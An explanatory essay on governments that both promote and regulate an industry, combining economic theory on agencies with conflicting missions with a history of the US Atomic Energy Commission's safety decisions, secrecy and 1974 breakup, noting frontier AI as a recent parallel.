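# When governments both promote and regulate a technology, from atomic energy to frontier AI

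## What are the two roles, and why might they clash?

Many governments both promote and regulate the same industry. A government acts as a promoter when it helps an industry grow by funding it, owning it, buying from it, exporting for it or championing it in public. It acts as a regulator when it limits the industry's harms by setting rules, licensing, inspecting and punishing. The best-known case is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built up the nuclear power industry and licensed its reactors until Congress broke the agency up in 1974, but agencies for aviation, medicines and public forests have also held both roles. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, is a recent addition. Critics of such arrangements expect promotion to take priority over regulation. Defenders reply that somebody has to weigh an industry's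 benefits against its harms, and that an official who looks only at the harms will do it badly.

The two roles do not always conflict. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, an article on US agencies with several goals, borrows from economics the distinction between complements and substitutes. Two tasks are complements if effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. Safety and growth are often complements over the long run, since people will not fly with an airline that crashes, but they are substitutes when an inspector has to decide whether to ground a fleet.

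### Four ways of holding both roles

The simplest arrangement is a combined mandate, which legally requires one agency to both promote and regulate a technology. US aviation law, in the version that Biber cites, instructs the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce." The same leaders are then responsible for both growth and accidents, and they have to deal with any conflict between growth and safety.

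A government can instead separate the two roles, giving them to different staff, agencies or levels of government. But if both agencies report to one minister, that minister still faces the conflict. The regulator may make an honest recommendation, and the minister, who is also responsible for the industry's growth, may overrule it or hint beforehand at what would be welcome. Making the regulator independent is meant to prevent this, because ministers or a president cannot legally direct an independent regulator's decisions or freely dismiss its heads. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on the design of regulatory agencies, treats independence as a matter of degree, because legal protection and actual freedom often differ. An agency whose heads are protected from dismissal may still need politicians to approve its funding every year. Many scholars therefore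 consider funding from industry fees a stronger safeguard. Others suspect that fees make the regulator dependent on the industry, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence of this.

When a government owns a stake in a company it regulates, the conflict between its two roles becomes financial. A public stake is a government's shares in a company or its right to some of the company's revenue. A state-owned company is one in which the government holds all the shares or a controlling part. Even if the regulator is a separate or independent agency, the state loses money when that agency acts against the company. One partial remedy is arm's-length ownership, in which the stake is held by a body that ministers and regulators do not direct day to day.

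A government may also favour a company it does not own. A national champion is a company, usually private, whose success a government treats as a national goal. Because this conflict does not appear in any statute or set of accounts, it is hard to see and even harder to remove through legislation.

All four differ from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees because of that industry's influence. Capture requires an industry that lobbies, or at least one that can offer regulators jobs later. Biber's central claim is that an agency with conflicting goals will err in a predictable direction even if nobody lobbies it and its staff sincerely want what the legislature wants.

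### Effort goes where someone can count it

The claim rests on a model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with the example of schoolteachers. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argue that teachers paid this way will drill whatever the test covers and neglect curiosity and good writing. The model shows under what conditions those critics are right.

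In a simple version, a worker splits effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The burden on the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total effort. The employer sees only a noisy measure of effort on each task, so it pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α₁ per measured unit of task 1 and α₂ per measured unit of task 2. Since both tasks are equally burdensome, the worker puts all effort into task 1 if α₁ exceeds α₂, and works on both only when the two rates are equal.

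Equal rates become expensive when task 2 is hard to measure, because the bonus on it then depends largely on luck and a risk-averse worker wants compensation for that. In the model the compensation comes to ½rα₂²σ₂², where r is the worker's risk aversion and σ₂² is the variance of the measurement error. As the error grows, the employer does best to lower both rates, and in the extreme case to pay a flat wage, even though task 1 is easy to measure. The alternative is to divide the work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give one of the most direct theoretical arguments for doing so. They find that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the poorly measured ones to another, so that strong rewards for the former cannot draw effort away from the latter.

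The argument about teachers extends easily to agencies. Reactor orders and aircraft exports are easy to count, but the accidents that inspections prevent are not. Civil servants don't earn piece rates, and Biber concedes that legislatures and presidents have blunter tools, such as hostile hearings, budget cuts and the removal of appointees. Biber argues that these are still enough to make agencies overperform on goals that are easy to measure and neglect conflicting goals that are hard to measure. In one example, taken from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, FBI agents long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, which were easy to investigate and prosecute, and paid less attention to drug distribution and organised crime. The distortion occurs only if overseers are unsure of the agency's loyalty, since otherwise they could reward it for everything.

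The theory predicts that an agency will neglect whatever is hard to count. In some industries that is the benefit, so safety need not always lose. The US Food and Drug Administration must keep unsafe drugs off the market and get good ones to patients promptly. When a drug kills people, its victims can be identified, but most patients who die waiting for a drug still under review never know that it would have saved them. The agency could therefore lean towards caution for the same reason that a reactor-building agency leans towards construction.

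### Vague missions and careers

Officials also work to build reputations that could earn them a promotion or a job elsewhere. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) shows that giving officials several missions weakens this incentive, and weakens it further when outsiders cannot tell which mission they are pursuing. Tirole's earlier paper, *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), explains the reasoning in an easy-to-follow way.

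Suppose an official's visible results equal talent multiplied by effort, and future employers use those results to estimate talent. If employers believe the official works hard at licensing, a good licensing record raises their estimate, which gives the official a reason to work hard at it. If they believe the official ignores licensing, they infer nothing from the record, and the official has no reason to make the effort. Either belief is therefore self-fulfilling. When the same official has a second task, such as attracting investment, more outcomes are possible. Employers and officials may settle on promotion, regulation, or a balance of the two as what counts.

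The balance is fragile. In Tirole's example, an official with a slight private preference for one task drops the other, observers adjust their expectations, and the balanced outcome disappears. In another, "fuzzy" outcome, some officials pursue one mission and some the other, and observers do not know who is doing which. Observers then give less than full credit for success and less than full blame for failure, so officials put in less effort than they would with one clear mission.

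On this theory, an agency with a combined mandate will either drift towards one role or be slack in both. Tirole suggests that a clear statute, a forceful leader or the norms of a profession can influence which role prevails. He gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission, where lawyers emphasise the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, each group with its own future employers in mind. An agency full of safety engineers might therefore drift towards safety. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole add that a combined agency ends up with less autonomy because having several missions weakens its officials' incentives, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to make such an agency independent.

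### Bad news about one's own projects

Besides putting their effort elsewhere, the staff of a combined agency may prefer not to find out what their projects are doing. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which sold timber from public land and also had to protect the wildlife there. Congress added wildlife to the Service's goals in 1960 and strengthened that goal in 1976. During the 1970s, biologists began to warn that logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest threatened species such as the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to gather the data. Steven Yaffee, whose history of the dispute Biber draws on, attributed to its officials a "fundamental desire not to know more", since anything they learned could only get in the way of existing plans. In 1991, congressional auditors found that the Service and a sister agency usually did not carry out the wildlife monitoring that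 their own plans called for.

The Service had a reason to avoid commissioning owl surveys, since opponents could use a survey that found owls to challenge a timber sale. Hiring reinforced this habit. In the 1950s more than nine-tenths of the Service's professional staff were foresters, and its training taught them to see timber as the purpose of their job.

Biber treats the agency's structure as one influence among several, since the White House and powerful members of Congress were also pressing for timber. The Forest Service was also more a landowner than a regulator of private firms, so the parallel with a licensing agency is loose. But the staff's position is comparable, because they controlled the information that outsiders would use to judge the staff's own projects. Tirole makes the related point that an interest group has more potential to capture an agency when it gains from keeping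 information hidden than when it gains from disclosure. Under a combined mandate, the officials who hold the information can have that interest themselves, even if nobody lobbies them.

### When a rule costs the treasury money

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when a safety rule cuts that company's profits. Even without shares, it would lose some of the tax it collects from the industry, so a stake deepens a concern that finance ministries already have. But a stake also ties the government's interests to one particular company, perhaps against its rivals.

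Tirole describes how governments divide the supervision of state-owned companies between two ministries. A "spending ministry" develops the industry and tends to be lenient, while a finance ministry watches the budget deficit. In his model, the finance ministry's narrow focus is useful because a company that knows a tough ministry will take over if costs run away has a reason to keep them down. A benevolent government with no such division would finish any half-built project whose remaining benefits exceeded its remaining costs, and a company that knew this would have less reason to control its costs.

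When the same division is applied to a safety rule, the ministries' narrow goals may do harm. A ministry responsible for budget balance will notice the dividend lost to the rule but has no particular reason to notice the injuries the rule prevents. Much then depends on who oversees the two ministries. Tirole remarks that a prime minister who added up all the goals and routinely took over the ministers' tasks would recreate a government with a single master. He is discussing cost control, but the point applies equally to a promoter and a regulator who share a minister.

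### An illustration with invented numbers

Some invented figures can illustrate the size of the money effect. A company wants to release a product that has a 2% chance of causing $520bn in harm, which is an expected harm of $10.4bn. Holding the product back would cost society $10bn. Because this is less than the expected harm, a neutral official holds it back.

Now suppose the state owns 5% of the company and the official adds the state's share of the loss to the cost to society. The apparent cost rises to $10.5bn and the decision reverses. A 50% stake raises the apparent cost to $15bn. With these numbers, any stake above 4% reverses the decision.

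A regulator who ignores the cost of delay makes the opposite error when the risk is smaller. If the chance of the same harm is 0.5%, the expected harm is $2.6bn, and the neutral official releases the product, but this regulator still holds it back.

| How the official counts the cost | Apparent cost | Decision at 2% risk | Decision at 0.5% risk | Risk above which the official holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
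| Neutrally | $10bn | Hold back | Release | 1.92% |
| Adds a 5% stake | $10.5bn | Release | Release | 2.02% |
| Adds a 50% stake | $15bn | Release | Release | 2.88% |
| Ignores the cost | $0 | Hold back | Hold back | 0% |

As the last column shows, a small stake changes the decision only within a narrow range of risks. With a 5% stake, that range is 1.92% to 2.02%, and the resulting mistake costs society at most $0.5bn in expectation. With a 50% stake, the range is wider and the expected cost can approach $5bn. The regulator who ignores costs loses $7.4bn in the low-risk case, but that doesn't make this regulator worse in general, since other numbers would give a different ranking.

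The example assumes that the official knows the risk, cares only about expected values and decides once. It also assumes that the whole $10bn falls on the company's owners and that the harm falls on everybody else. In practice a disaster might ruin the company, and the state would then lose as a shareholder too, which gives it a reason to be careful. Most important, the official counts the state's share of the loss twice, once as part of the $10bn and again on its own. Economists do give public money some extra weight, because the taxes that replace it do economic damage, but that justifies adding only an allowance for that damage.

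The example leaves out political credit and errors in estimating risk, both of which probably matter more than dividends. A president who has stood beside a company's founders and promised that the country will lead the world has something to lose from a delay, whether or not the treasury owns a share. In the 2% case, political credit that officials value at more than $0.4bn is enough by itself to reverse the decision. If the true chance of harm is 5% but an agency that never collected the data estimates it at 1.5%, even a neutral official will release the product, at an expected net loss of $16bn. Because missing information can distort any decision, while a stake distorts only close ones, the unsurveyed owls are a more serious warning than the lost dividend.

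### The case for keeping the roles together

The best argument for combining the roles is that a regulator with no responsibility for an industry's benefits has little reason to measure them, and so may ignore the benefits lost through delay. Lee (2019), a law professor, criticises the idea that each agency should stick to a core mission. An agency that puts its core mission ahead of everything else gives selective attention to its other concerns. Biber finds the same fault in agencies with several goals, and a legislature does not remove it by striking one of those goals from the statute.

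Expertise is another reason to combine the roles. The people who know how a new technology fails are often the people who helped to build it, and a government may not be able to hire separate groups of them to promote and regulate it. Carrigan and Poole list shared information and less duplication among the gains from combining missions, but they also note that priorities become less clear, which can reduce employees' motivation and effort. Tirole reports two models, one by Klaus Schmidt and one by Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig, in which a government learns more about a company's costs by owning it than it could by regulating it from outside. Both models also include a reason to prefer a less informed government, since it may be malevolent or unable to resist seizing the returns on the company's investment.

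Combining missions in one agency can also make them easier to coordinate. For example, where to build a road and which habitat to protect need to be decided together if they concern the same valley. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), prompted by the reorganisations that followed the US housing crash and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, models this formally. It finds that uncertainty about priorities does damage, but that one agency with competing missions can still do better than two agencies with one mission each, because the tasks behind the missions may need coordinating. Coordination matters most when the uncertainty is most harmful. This does not justify every combined mandate. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* links poor performance to programmes in which the same staff must both support and restrain the same target, and a body that finances a reactor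 and then licenses it is a very clear case.

Despite the criticism of agencies with many goals, Biber does not recommend splitting them as a rule, because the goals are often too entangled to separate. Another option is to keep the agency whole and have a second agency monitor it. The second agency may only be able to comment, acting as a lobbyist inside government, or it may have the power to block decisions. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has something close to that power over federal projects that threaten endangered species. A veto protects the neglected goal better than a comment does, but it causes more delay and lawsuits.

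### The case for rival bodies

Defenders of the combined agency assume that one official can gather the evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to doubt this. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises it, the argument starts from the fact that decisions are easier to verify than information. A government can see whether an investigation changed policy, but it cannot easily specify in advance what good evidence would look like, so it tends to reward investigators by results.

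Tirole's 1993 paper contains an early version with simple algebra. An investigator can search for evidence in favour of a project, against it, or both. Each search takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. Evidence on only one side moves the decision that way, while evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the decision unchanged, as if the investigator had found nothing. If x is 60% and the investigator earns a reward whenever the decision moves, searching one side earns the reward 60% of the time. Searching both sides takes twice the effort and earns the reward only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Whenever x is above one half, no reward scheme based only on the decision will induce one person to search both sides.

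Two people will each do one of the searches if the government pays them K/(x(1 − x)) when their own side wins and nothing otherwise. Each side wins with probability x(1 − x), so the expected pay just covers the effort. On this view, a ministry that argues for industry and an agency that argues for safety act like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and neither needs to be impartial.

One drawback of rivalry is that advocates hide evidence that hurts their case. A ministry of energy that discovers nuclear power will be expensive has no reason to mention it. Tirole expects such a system to stay with the status quo too often, since one camp may be hiding evidence against its own cause while the other has found nothing. A promoter separated from the regulator may therefore take the best safety information with it, which is a version of the defenders' point about shared expertise. Rivalry can also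 be expensive. Beniers and colleagues, who assume that advocates cannot conceal evidence, find that when two advocates search at the same time, over two stages, each must be paid more than enough to cover its effort, or one will stop looking once the other has found something. In most European countries, spending ministries make their case for the budget first, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. Taking turns makes it cheaper to motivate the advocates, but the decision comes more slowly or rests on less evidence.

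Rivalry between a promoter and a regulator also requires someone to decide between them. Tirole assumes that this person picks the policy that is best for society on the evidence, and calls this a strong assumption. In a government, the decision usually falls to a minister or a president. Unlike a court judge, who has no stake in the case, they may be the industry's most prominent promoter.

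## What went wrong at the Atomic Energy Commission?

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime project that had built the atomic bomb. Its main duties were to produce fissionable material and develop weapons (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). Private companies could not own reactors, so there was no industry to regulate. Five commissioners chosen by the president ran the agency. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supervised it and handled every bill on the subject. The committee had nine members from the House and nine from the Senate, and the law required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed".

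The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The Commission now had to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards, while still making bombs. The country had no urgent need for the electricity. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials mainly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would gain prestige and allies by building power reactors first.

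Electricity companies were wary because nuclear power would cost more than coal for years and many engineering questions were still open. The Commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidize their own research, and let them use nuclear fuel free for seven years. The Democratic majority on the Joint Committee thought even this was too slow. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill that would have made the Commission build six pilot plants itself, so the commissioners badly needed to show that private companies were building.

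Most of the detailed history of what followed comes from J. Samuel Walker, who wrote it as historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that took over regulation in 1975. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) states that the agency left him free to draw his own conclusions. Those conclusions are often fairer to the old Commission than its critics were, although a successor agency has some interest in a history that shows its predecessor had to be replaced.

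### The Fermi permit

The Commission required a company to get a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before loading fuel. To get the permit, the company had to give only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger the public, and it could settle the remaining safety questions during construction. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application.

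In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi plant on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The plant would use a fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes but is much more complex than the water-cooled reactors engineers already knew. The commission's advisers reported that too little was known to be confident that the reactor could run safely there. They also doubted that the group could answer their questions on its proposed schedule.

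The Joint Committee found out about the report almost by accident. At a budget hearing in June, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, mentioned that he would attend the plant's ground-breaking on 8 August. He was trying to show that private industry was making progress, but the Commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed what the advisers had concluded. The Commission then offered the Joint Committee a copy of the report on condition that it stay confidential, and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan.

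On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program." His remark is clear evidence that the Commission's role as promoter changed a safety decision. In the majority's defence, the company had agreed to carry out tests, the Commission's own regulatory staff was more optimistic than the advisers, and the permit was expressly conditional. But such a condition becomes harder to enforce as more money is spent on the plant, because refusing to license a finished plant wastes all of it. Tirole's point about half-built projects therefore applies to safety as well as to cost.

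The dispute led the Joint Committee's staff to consider separate agencies for promotion and regulation as early as 1956. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress chose smaller reforms in 1957. It made the advisers a statutory body and required published reports from them and a public hearing on every reactor. It attached these measures to the Price-Anderson Act, which the Commission and the industry badly wanted. The act added $500 million of government insurance per reactor to the $60 million that private insurers would offer.

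In 1961 the Commission separated promotion from regulation among its staff, but the five commissioners remained responsible for both. It moved the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the development programmes, to a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the commissioners. Safety research stayed under the general manager, in the division that developed reactors, so the regulators depended on the promoters for evidence.

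The Fermi plant began operating in the mid-1960s, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted. Two pieces of zirconium, installed as a safety measure, had come loose and blocked the flow of the liquid sodium that cooled the core. Only two of the 103 fuel assemblies were damaged, and the public was never in serious danger. The advisers of 1956 had worried about a general lack of data on breeders, so the accident does not quite vindicate them. But the company's construction drawings had not shown the zirconium pieces, which suggests that some of the questions left for later had not been answered.

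### Why bigger reactors were harder to contain

By then the Commission's promotion had succeeded more than anyone had forecast. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. Most of the permits the Commission issued between 1963 and 1969 were for plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, even though operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less.

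A reactor's size mattered because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. The chain reaction stops almost at once, but radioactive fragments in the fuel continue to decay. Just after shutdown, this decay produces roughly 6% as much heat as the reactor makes at full power, or more than 150 megawatts in a large plant, and water has to carry that heat away. If the biggest pipe feeding the core broke, the high-pressure water would rush out, and emergency pumps would have to spray or flood the core with more. If the pumps failed, the fuel would melt, sink to the bottom of the steel vessel that holds the core and melt through it.

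Engineers had treated the containment building around the reactor vessel as the last line of defence. They were confident that in a small plant it would hold even if the whole core melted. Large plants produced more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion, so each cubic metre had to absorb more heat and pressure. Molten fuel might also sink through the concrete floor, which engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome". It might cause a steam explosion if it met water, or release explosive gases.

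In the summer of 1966, the advisers realized that because containment could no longer be counted on to hold if everything else failed, the public's safety depended on preventing a meltdown. That depended on emergency cooling systems, which nobody had tested in a real accident or anything close to one. The advisers drafted a strongly worded letter to Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had chaired the Commission since 1961, calling for vigorous research on better emergency cooling and on ways for a plant to survive a meltdown without it. They wanted the research well advanced within two years.

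The commissioners asked the advisers not to send the letter. According to Walker, at a meeting on 8 September Seaborg worried that the letter could harm the industry, and others worried that the public would misunderstand it. Seaborg offered a task force to study the question. The advisers agreed, though some members protested, partly because they feared that utilities already thought them hostile to reactors.

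Half of the task force's twelve members came from industry, and its chairman, William Ergen, warned the advisers that its report might turn out too optimistic. In the report, published in October 1967, the task force nevertheless acknowledged that nobody could be certain that containment would survive a meltdown. It also judged the existing cooling systems reliable enough to prevent one. The Commission's staff had drafted several press releases, and the commissioners chose the least informative. They also removed the report's serial number, which made the report harder to obtain.

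### Safety money for the breeder

The regulators now needed experiments. The most important, the loss-of-fluid tests (LOFT), were to take place in Idaho, in a small reactor built so that researchers could drain its coolant on purpose. In 1967 the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, expected to finish the tests in 1972. By early 1970 the Commission did not expect the main nuclear experiments to begin before late 1974.

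Money was one cause of the delay. The Vietnam war and new social programmes had squeezed the federal budget, and the budget office asked why safety research should keep growing when the Commission was already licensing reactors as safe. The Commission replied that many safety questions were still open. The budget office allowed no large increase, so Milton Shaw, the head of reactor development, had to choose between water-cooled reactors, which utilities were building, and the breeder, which Seaborg and the Joint Committee saw as the future of energy. He chose the breeder. Yearly spending on water-cooled reactor safety fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in the 1969 budget year and $7 million in 1970.

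These were modest sums, and the breeder needed safety research too. Moving all $7 million back would at best have returned spending to its old level. LOFT also had problems unrelated to promotion. Phillips managed it badly, a change of purpose in 1967 required redesigning the equipment and almost halted construction for two years, and Shaw insisted on quality standards that the contractor thought excessive for a reactor built to test an accident. But the cuts ended or suspended other experiments, and laboratories laid off researchers. The regulatory staff could not prevent this. Walker finds it unclear how strongly the staff objected and thinks objections would have been futile, because only the commissioners could overrule Shaw and they agreed with his priorities.

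Nuclear manufacturers told the Commission that their designs were safe without further research, and that it was spending too much on studying accidents that would never happen. They also declined to pay for more tests themselves.

### Ninety per cent of the water

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small-scale tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had drained the model, without reaching the core. In February 1971, the researchers reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant."

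The result could not show that a real plant would fail in the same way. The model core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor. It also had a single loop of piping, while commercial plants had two to four, so water that would have reached a real core by another route flowed out of the break instead. The engineers were alarmed because their calculations had not predicted the result. The Commission relied on similar calculations to judge whether full-sized plants were safe. One of the scientists said they felt fairly sure that they could flood a real core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have."

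Other experiments also went badly. Fuel sits inside thin zirconium tubes, and if these swell or shatter, cooling water can no longer circulate between them. Manufacturers claimed the tubes would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. Scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the Commission's own laboratories, found that the tubes became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that the tubes could swell by more than 100%, whereas industry tests had suggested a limit of 60%.

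Price gave a group of senior regulatory staff a month to review the problem. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the group, learned from the development division that the model used in the failed tests had already been dismantled, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve researchers working on such tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

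The Commission kept the results to itself. Price wanted no public discussion until Hanauer had reported, and the commissioners did not even tell the Joint Committee, which they were legally required to keep informed. Seaborg wrote to the committee's chairman only after two of its members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page. Seaborg asked the budget office to restore the safety money and got $2 million. One of his senior managers thought the work needed another $30 million or $40 million.

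### Interim rules and a long hearing

On 19 June the Commission issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, without waiting for Hanauer's group to finish. In the worst loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel tubes had to stay below 2,300°F, and no more than 1% of their metal could react with water or steam. Designers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing its original coolant would be lost, as it had been in Idaho. Some plants could comply only by running at lower power. The expected reduction was 7% or 8% at two reactors in Florida and about 2% at two others.

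The criteria were therefore substantive, and the regulatory staff believed they were cautious enough to protect the public while research continued. But the Commission chose when to issue them for political reasons. The Joint Committee was to open hearings on slow licensing three days later, more than fifty applications were waiting, and President Nixon had just called the breeder reactor the country's best hope for clean energy. Walker concludes that the Commission would have waited for more test data if technical concerns had come first.

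The haste backfired. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics formed in 1969, called for a halt to new operating licences and described parts of the criteria as meaningless. Oak Ridge scientists privately doubted that the temperature limit was low enough. In December the board considering a licence for the Indian Point plant near New York said that, given these uncertainties, it did not have enough information to grant one.

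The Commission then held a single national hearing on emergency cooling to avoid repeating the same argument for every plant. The hearing opened in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. Walker and Wellock put the transcript at more than 22,000 pages, and a federal court found in *Nader v. Ray* (1973) that the safety phase alone, which ended in December 1972, produced over 22,000. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the critics who took part, point out that the Commission's own employees sat as the hearing board. The regulatory staff, all four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups appeared before the board.

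The resulting final rule was only somewhat stricter than the interim one. It lowered the temperature limit, for example, from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's refusal to shut down or restrict twenty plants that it had licensed under the interim criteria, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The court ruled only on whether the refusal was lawful and reasonable, which is easier to show than that the cooling would work. But Walker reports that engineers did eventually resolve the technical questions. By his account, the Commission ruined its own credibility by hiding a problem that was worrying but solvable.

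### Warm rivers, Calvert Cliffs and a salt mine

The Commission was also losing public trust over environmental disputes. Power plants draw in river or lake water to condense their steam and return it ten or twenty degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can kill fish. Nuclear plants released more waste heat than coal plants because they used their steam less efficiently. When critics asked the Commission to regulate this thermal pollution, it replied that the law let it control only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills that would have given it the power, unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. There was a reasonable argument for this, since a rule for nuclear plants alone might have sent utilities back to coal, which heats rivers and pollutes the air as well. But the Commission was arguing as a promoter of nuclear power, when people expected it to protect the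 rivers.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The Commission interpreted this duty narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to consider environmental issues at licensing hearings only if someone raised them, and then only from March 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act." Walker and Wellock attribute the Commission's attitude to its belief that nuclear power was good for the environment, its fear of longer licensing delays, and a staff nearly overwhelmed by applications.

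In Kansas the Commission was judging its own project. In 1970 it announced plans to bury highly radioactive waste in a disused salt mine at Lyons. State geologists objected that old oil and gas wells had pierced the salt, and that water pumped underground at a neighbouring salt works had disappeared. Either problem meant that water might reach the waste. The Commission gave up the site in 1972, after outsiders had found flaws that its own review should have caught.

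Seaborg resigned in the summer of 1971, and Nixon replaced him with James Schlesinger, a budget official. Schlesinger persuaded his colleagues not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. In October he told an audience of nuclear executives in Florida that their industry was nearly mature and must fight its own political and commercial battles. He said the Commission's job was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest." No previous chairman had said this. But the statute had not changed, and the Commission still owned the laboratories and was still developing the breeder reactor.

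### Rules the industry did not want

The regulatory staff often put safety ahead of promotion. In 1965 the advisers warned that the steel vessel around a large core might rupture, and manufacturers dismissed the idea as academic. Two years later the Commission issued detailed criteria for designing, building and inspecting these vessels, stricter than the engineering profession's own code. An industry committee protested that some were impossible to meet with existing technology. The Commission applied the criteria to new plants anyway, and the profession later adopted some of them.

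The staff also kept reactors out of city centres, although one manufacturer saw no need for further tests before building them there. When the staff judged a cooling system, they assumed that the largest pipe would break completely in two. One industry representative complained that pipes don't break that way. When the interim criteria forced a few plants to run below full power, the trade press reported that the industry was totally opposed.

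In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory that the Commission funded, estimated that the Commission's limits on radioactive emissions would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. The Commission and most radiation experts thought this far too high, but in June 1971 the Commission proposed design objectives that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Industry protested, although many plants were already at or near the new level. In 1968 most had released less than 1% of the permitted radioactivity in gases and less than 3% in liquids. The proposal shows that the Commission would tighten a rule against industry's wishes, but this one probably cost the industry much less than the vessel criteria did.

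### Mandate, ignorance and overload

We can judge what the combined mandate contributed by imagining a regulator with the same knowledge, staff and Congress, but no duty to promote. Such a regulator would probably have refused the Fermi permit in 1956, or at least postponed it, since Vance himself gave the development programme as the reason for going ahead. It would have had much less reason to stop the advisers' letter in 1966. It would also have had no breeder reactor project to move safety money to, although it would have faced the same sceptical budget office.

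The mandate seems to have distorted what the Commission chose to investigate and publish more than it distorted the rules, broadly as the theories of divided effort would predict. Walker and Wellock observe that the commissioners wanted "tangible signs of progress", and a reactor under construction was a more tangible sign than an unanswered question about steam pressure. The parallel with the Forest Service, which left its owls unsurveyed, is only partial. The Commission did fund the experiments that embarrassed it, although it provided too little money too late and then concealed the result.

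Other failures had different causes. Nobody had foreseen that steam would block the emergency water. A fully independent regulator would not have foreseen it either, though with steadier funding it might have discovered the problem sooner. Licensing was slow largely because the regulatory staff was overloaded. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year to more than eighteen months. Overload also partly explains why the commission read the environmental law narrowly.

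Walker thinks even the disagreement between the advisers and the regulatory staff over meltdowns came more from a professional difference than from a conflict between safety and promotion. The advisers could imagine reactors in cities one day, so they wanted much better equipment. The staff preferred to keep reactors away from cities and felt less urgency about the equipment. Walker also thinks that pressure from the developers influenced the staff, though without any direct interference.

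The secrecy of 1971 is the hardest failure to blame on the Commission's dual role. Seaborg had a breeder programme to protect, but Price, whose staff only regulated, also wanted silence. He had five plants ready for a decision, and the Joint Committee was rebuking the Commission for delay. A separate regulator under that pressure might have behaved no better. The Joint Committee championed the industry in Congress and was also the only body there that oversaw the Commission, and splitting the agency would not change that.

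### Two reasons for one law

By 1973 the Commission was "falling apart", according to a congressman quoted in an NRC (2014) account of the period. Its critics and Nixon could both support a bill to create a separate regulator, but for different reasons. The critics thought a separate regulator would be stricter, while Nixon wanted one largely because he hoped an agency with no other duties would license plants faster.

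Concern about energy supply did more than either hope to get the bill passed. Nixon's first plan, in 1971, would have moved energy policy into a large new department of natural resources and left the Commission running its own operations. In June 1973 he proposed turning the Commission's laboratories into an agency for research on every kind of energy, with a separate commission for nuclear licensing. This plan was tied to a disputed reorganisation of the Interior Department. That November, as the energy shortage worsened, he asked Congress on national television to consider the research agency separately, as a step towards national self-sufficiency. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), also puts energy first. It lists consolidating energy research as the bill's first purpose and improving nuclear regulation as its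 second. Separating the roles is an additional purpose, in response to growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between them.

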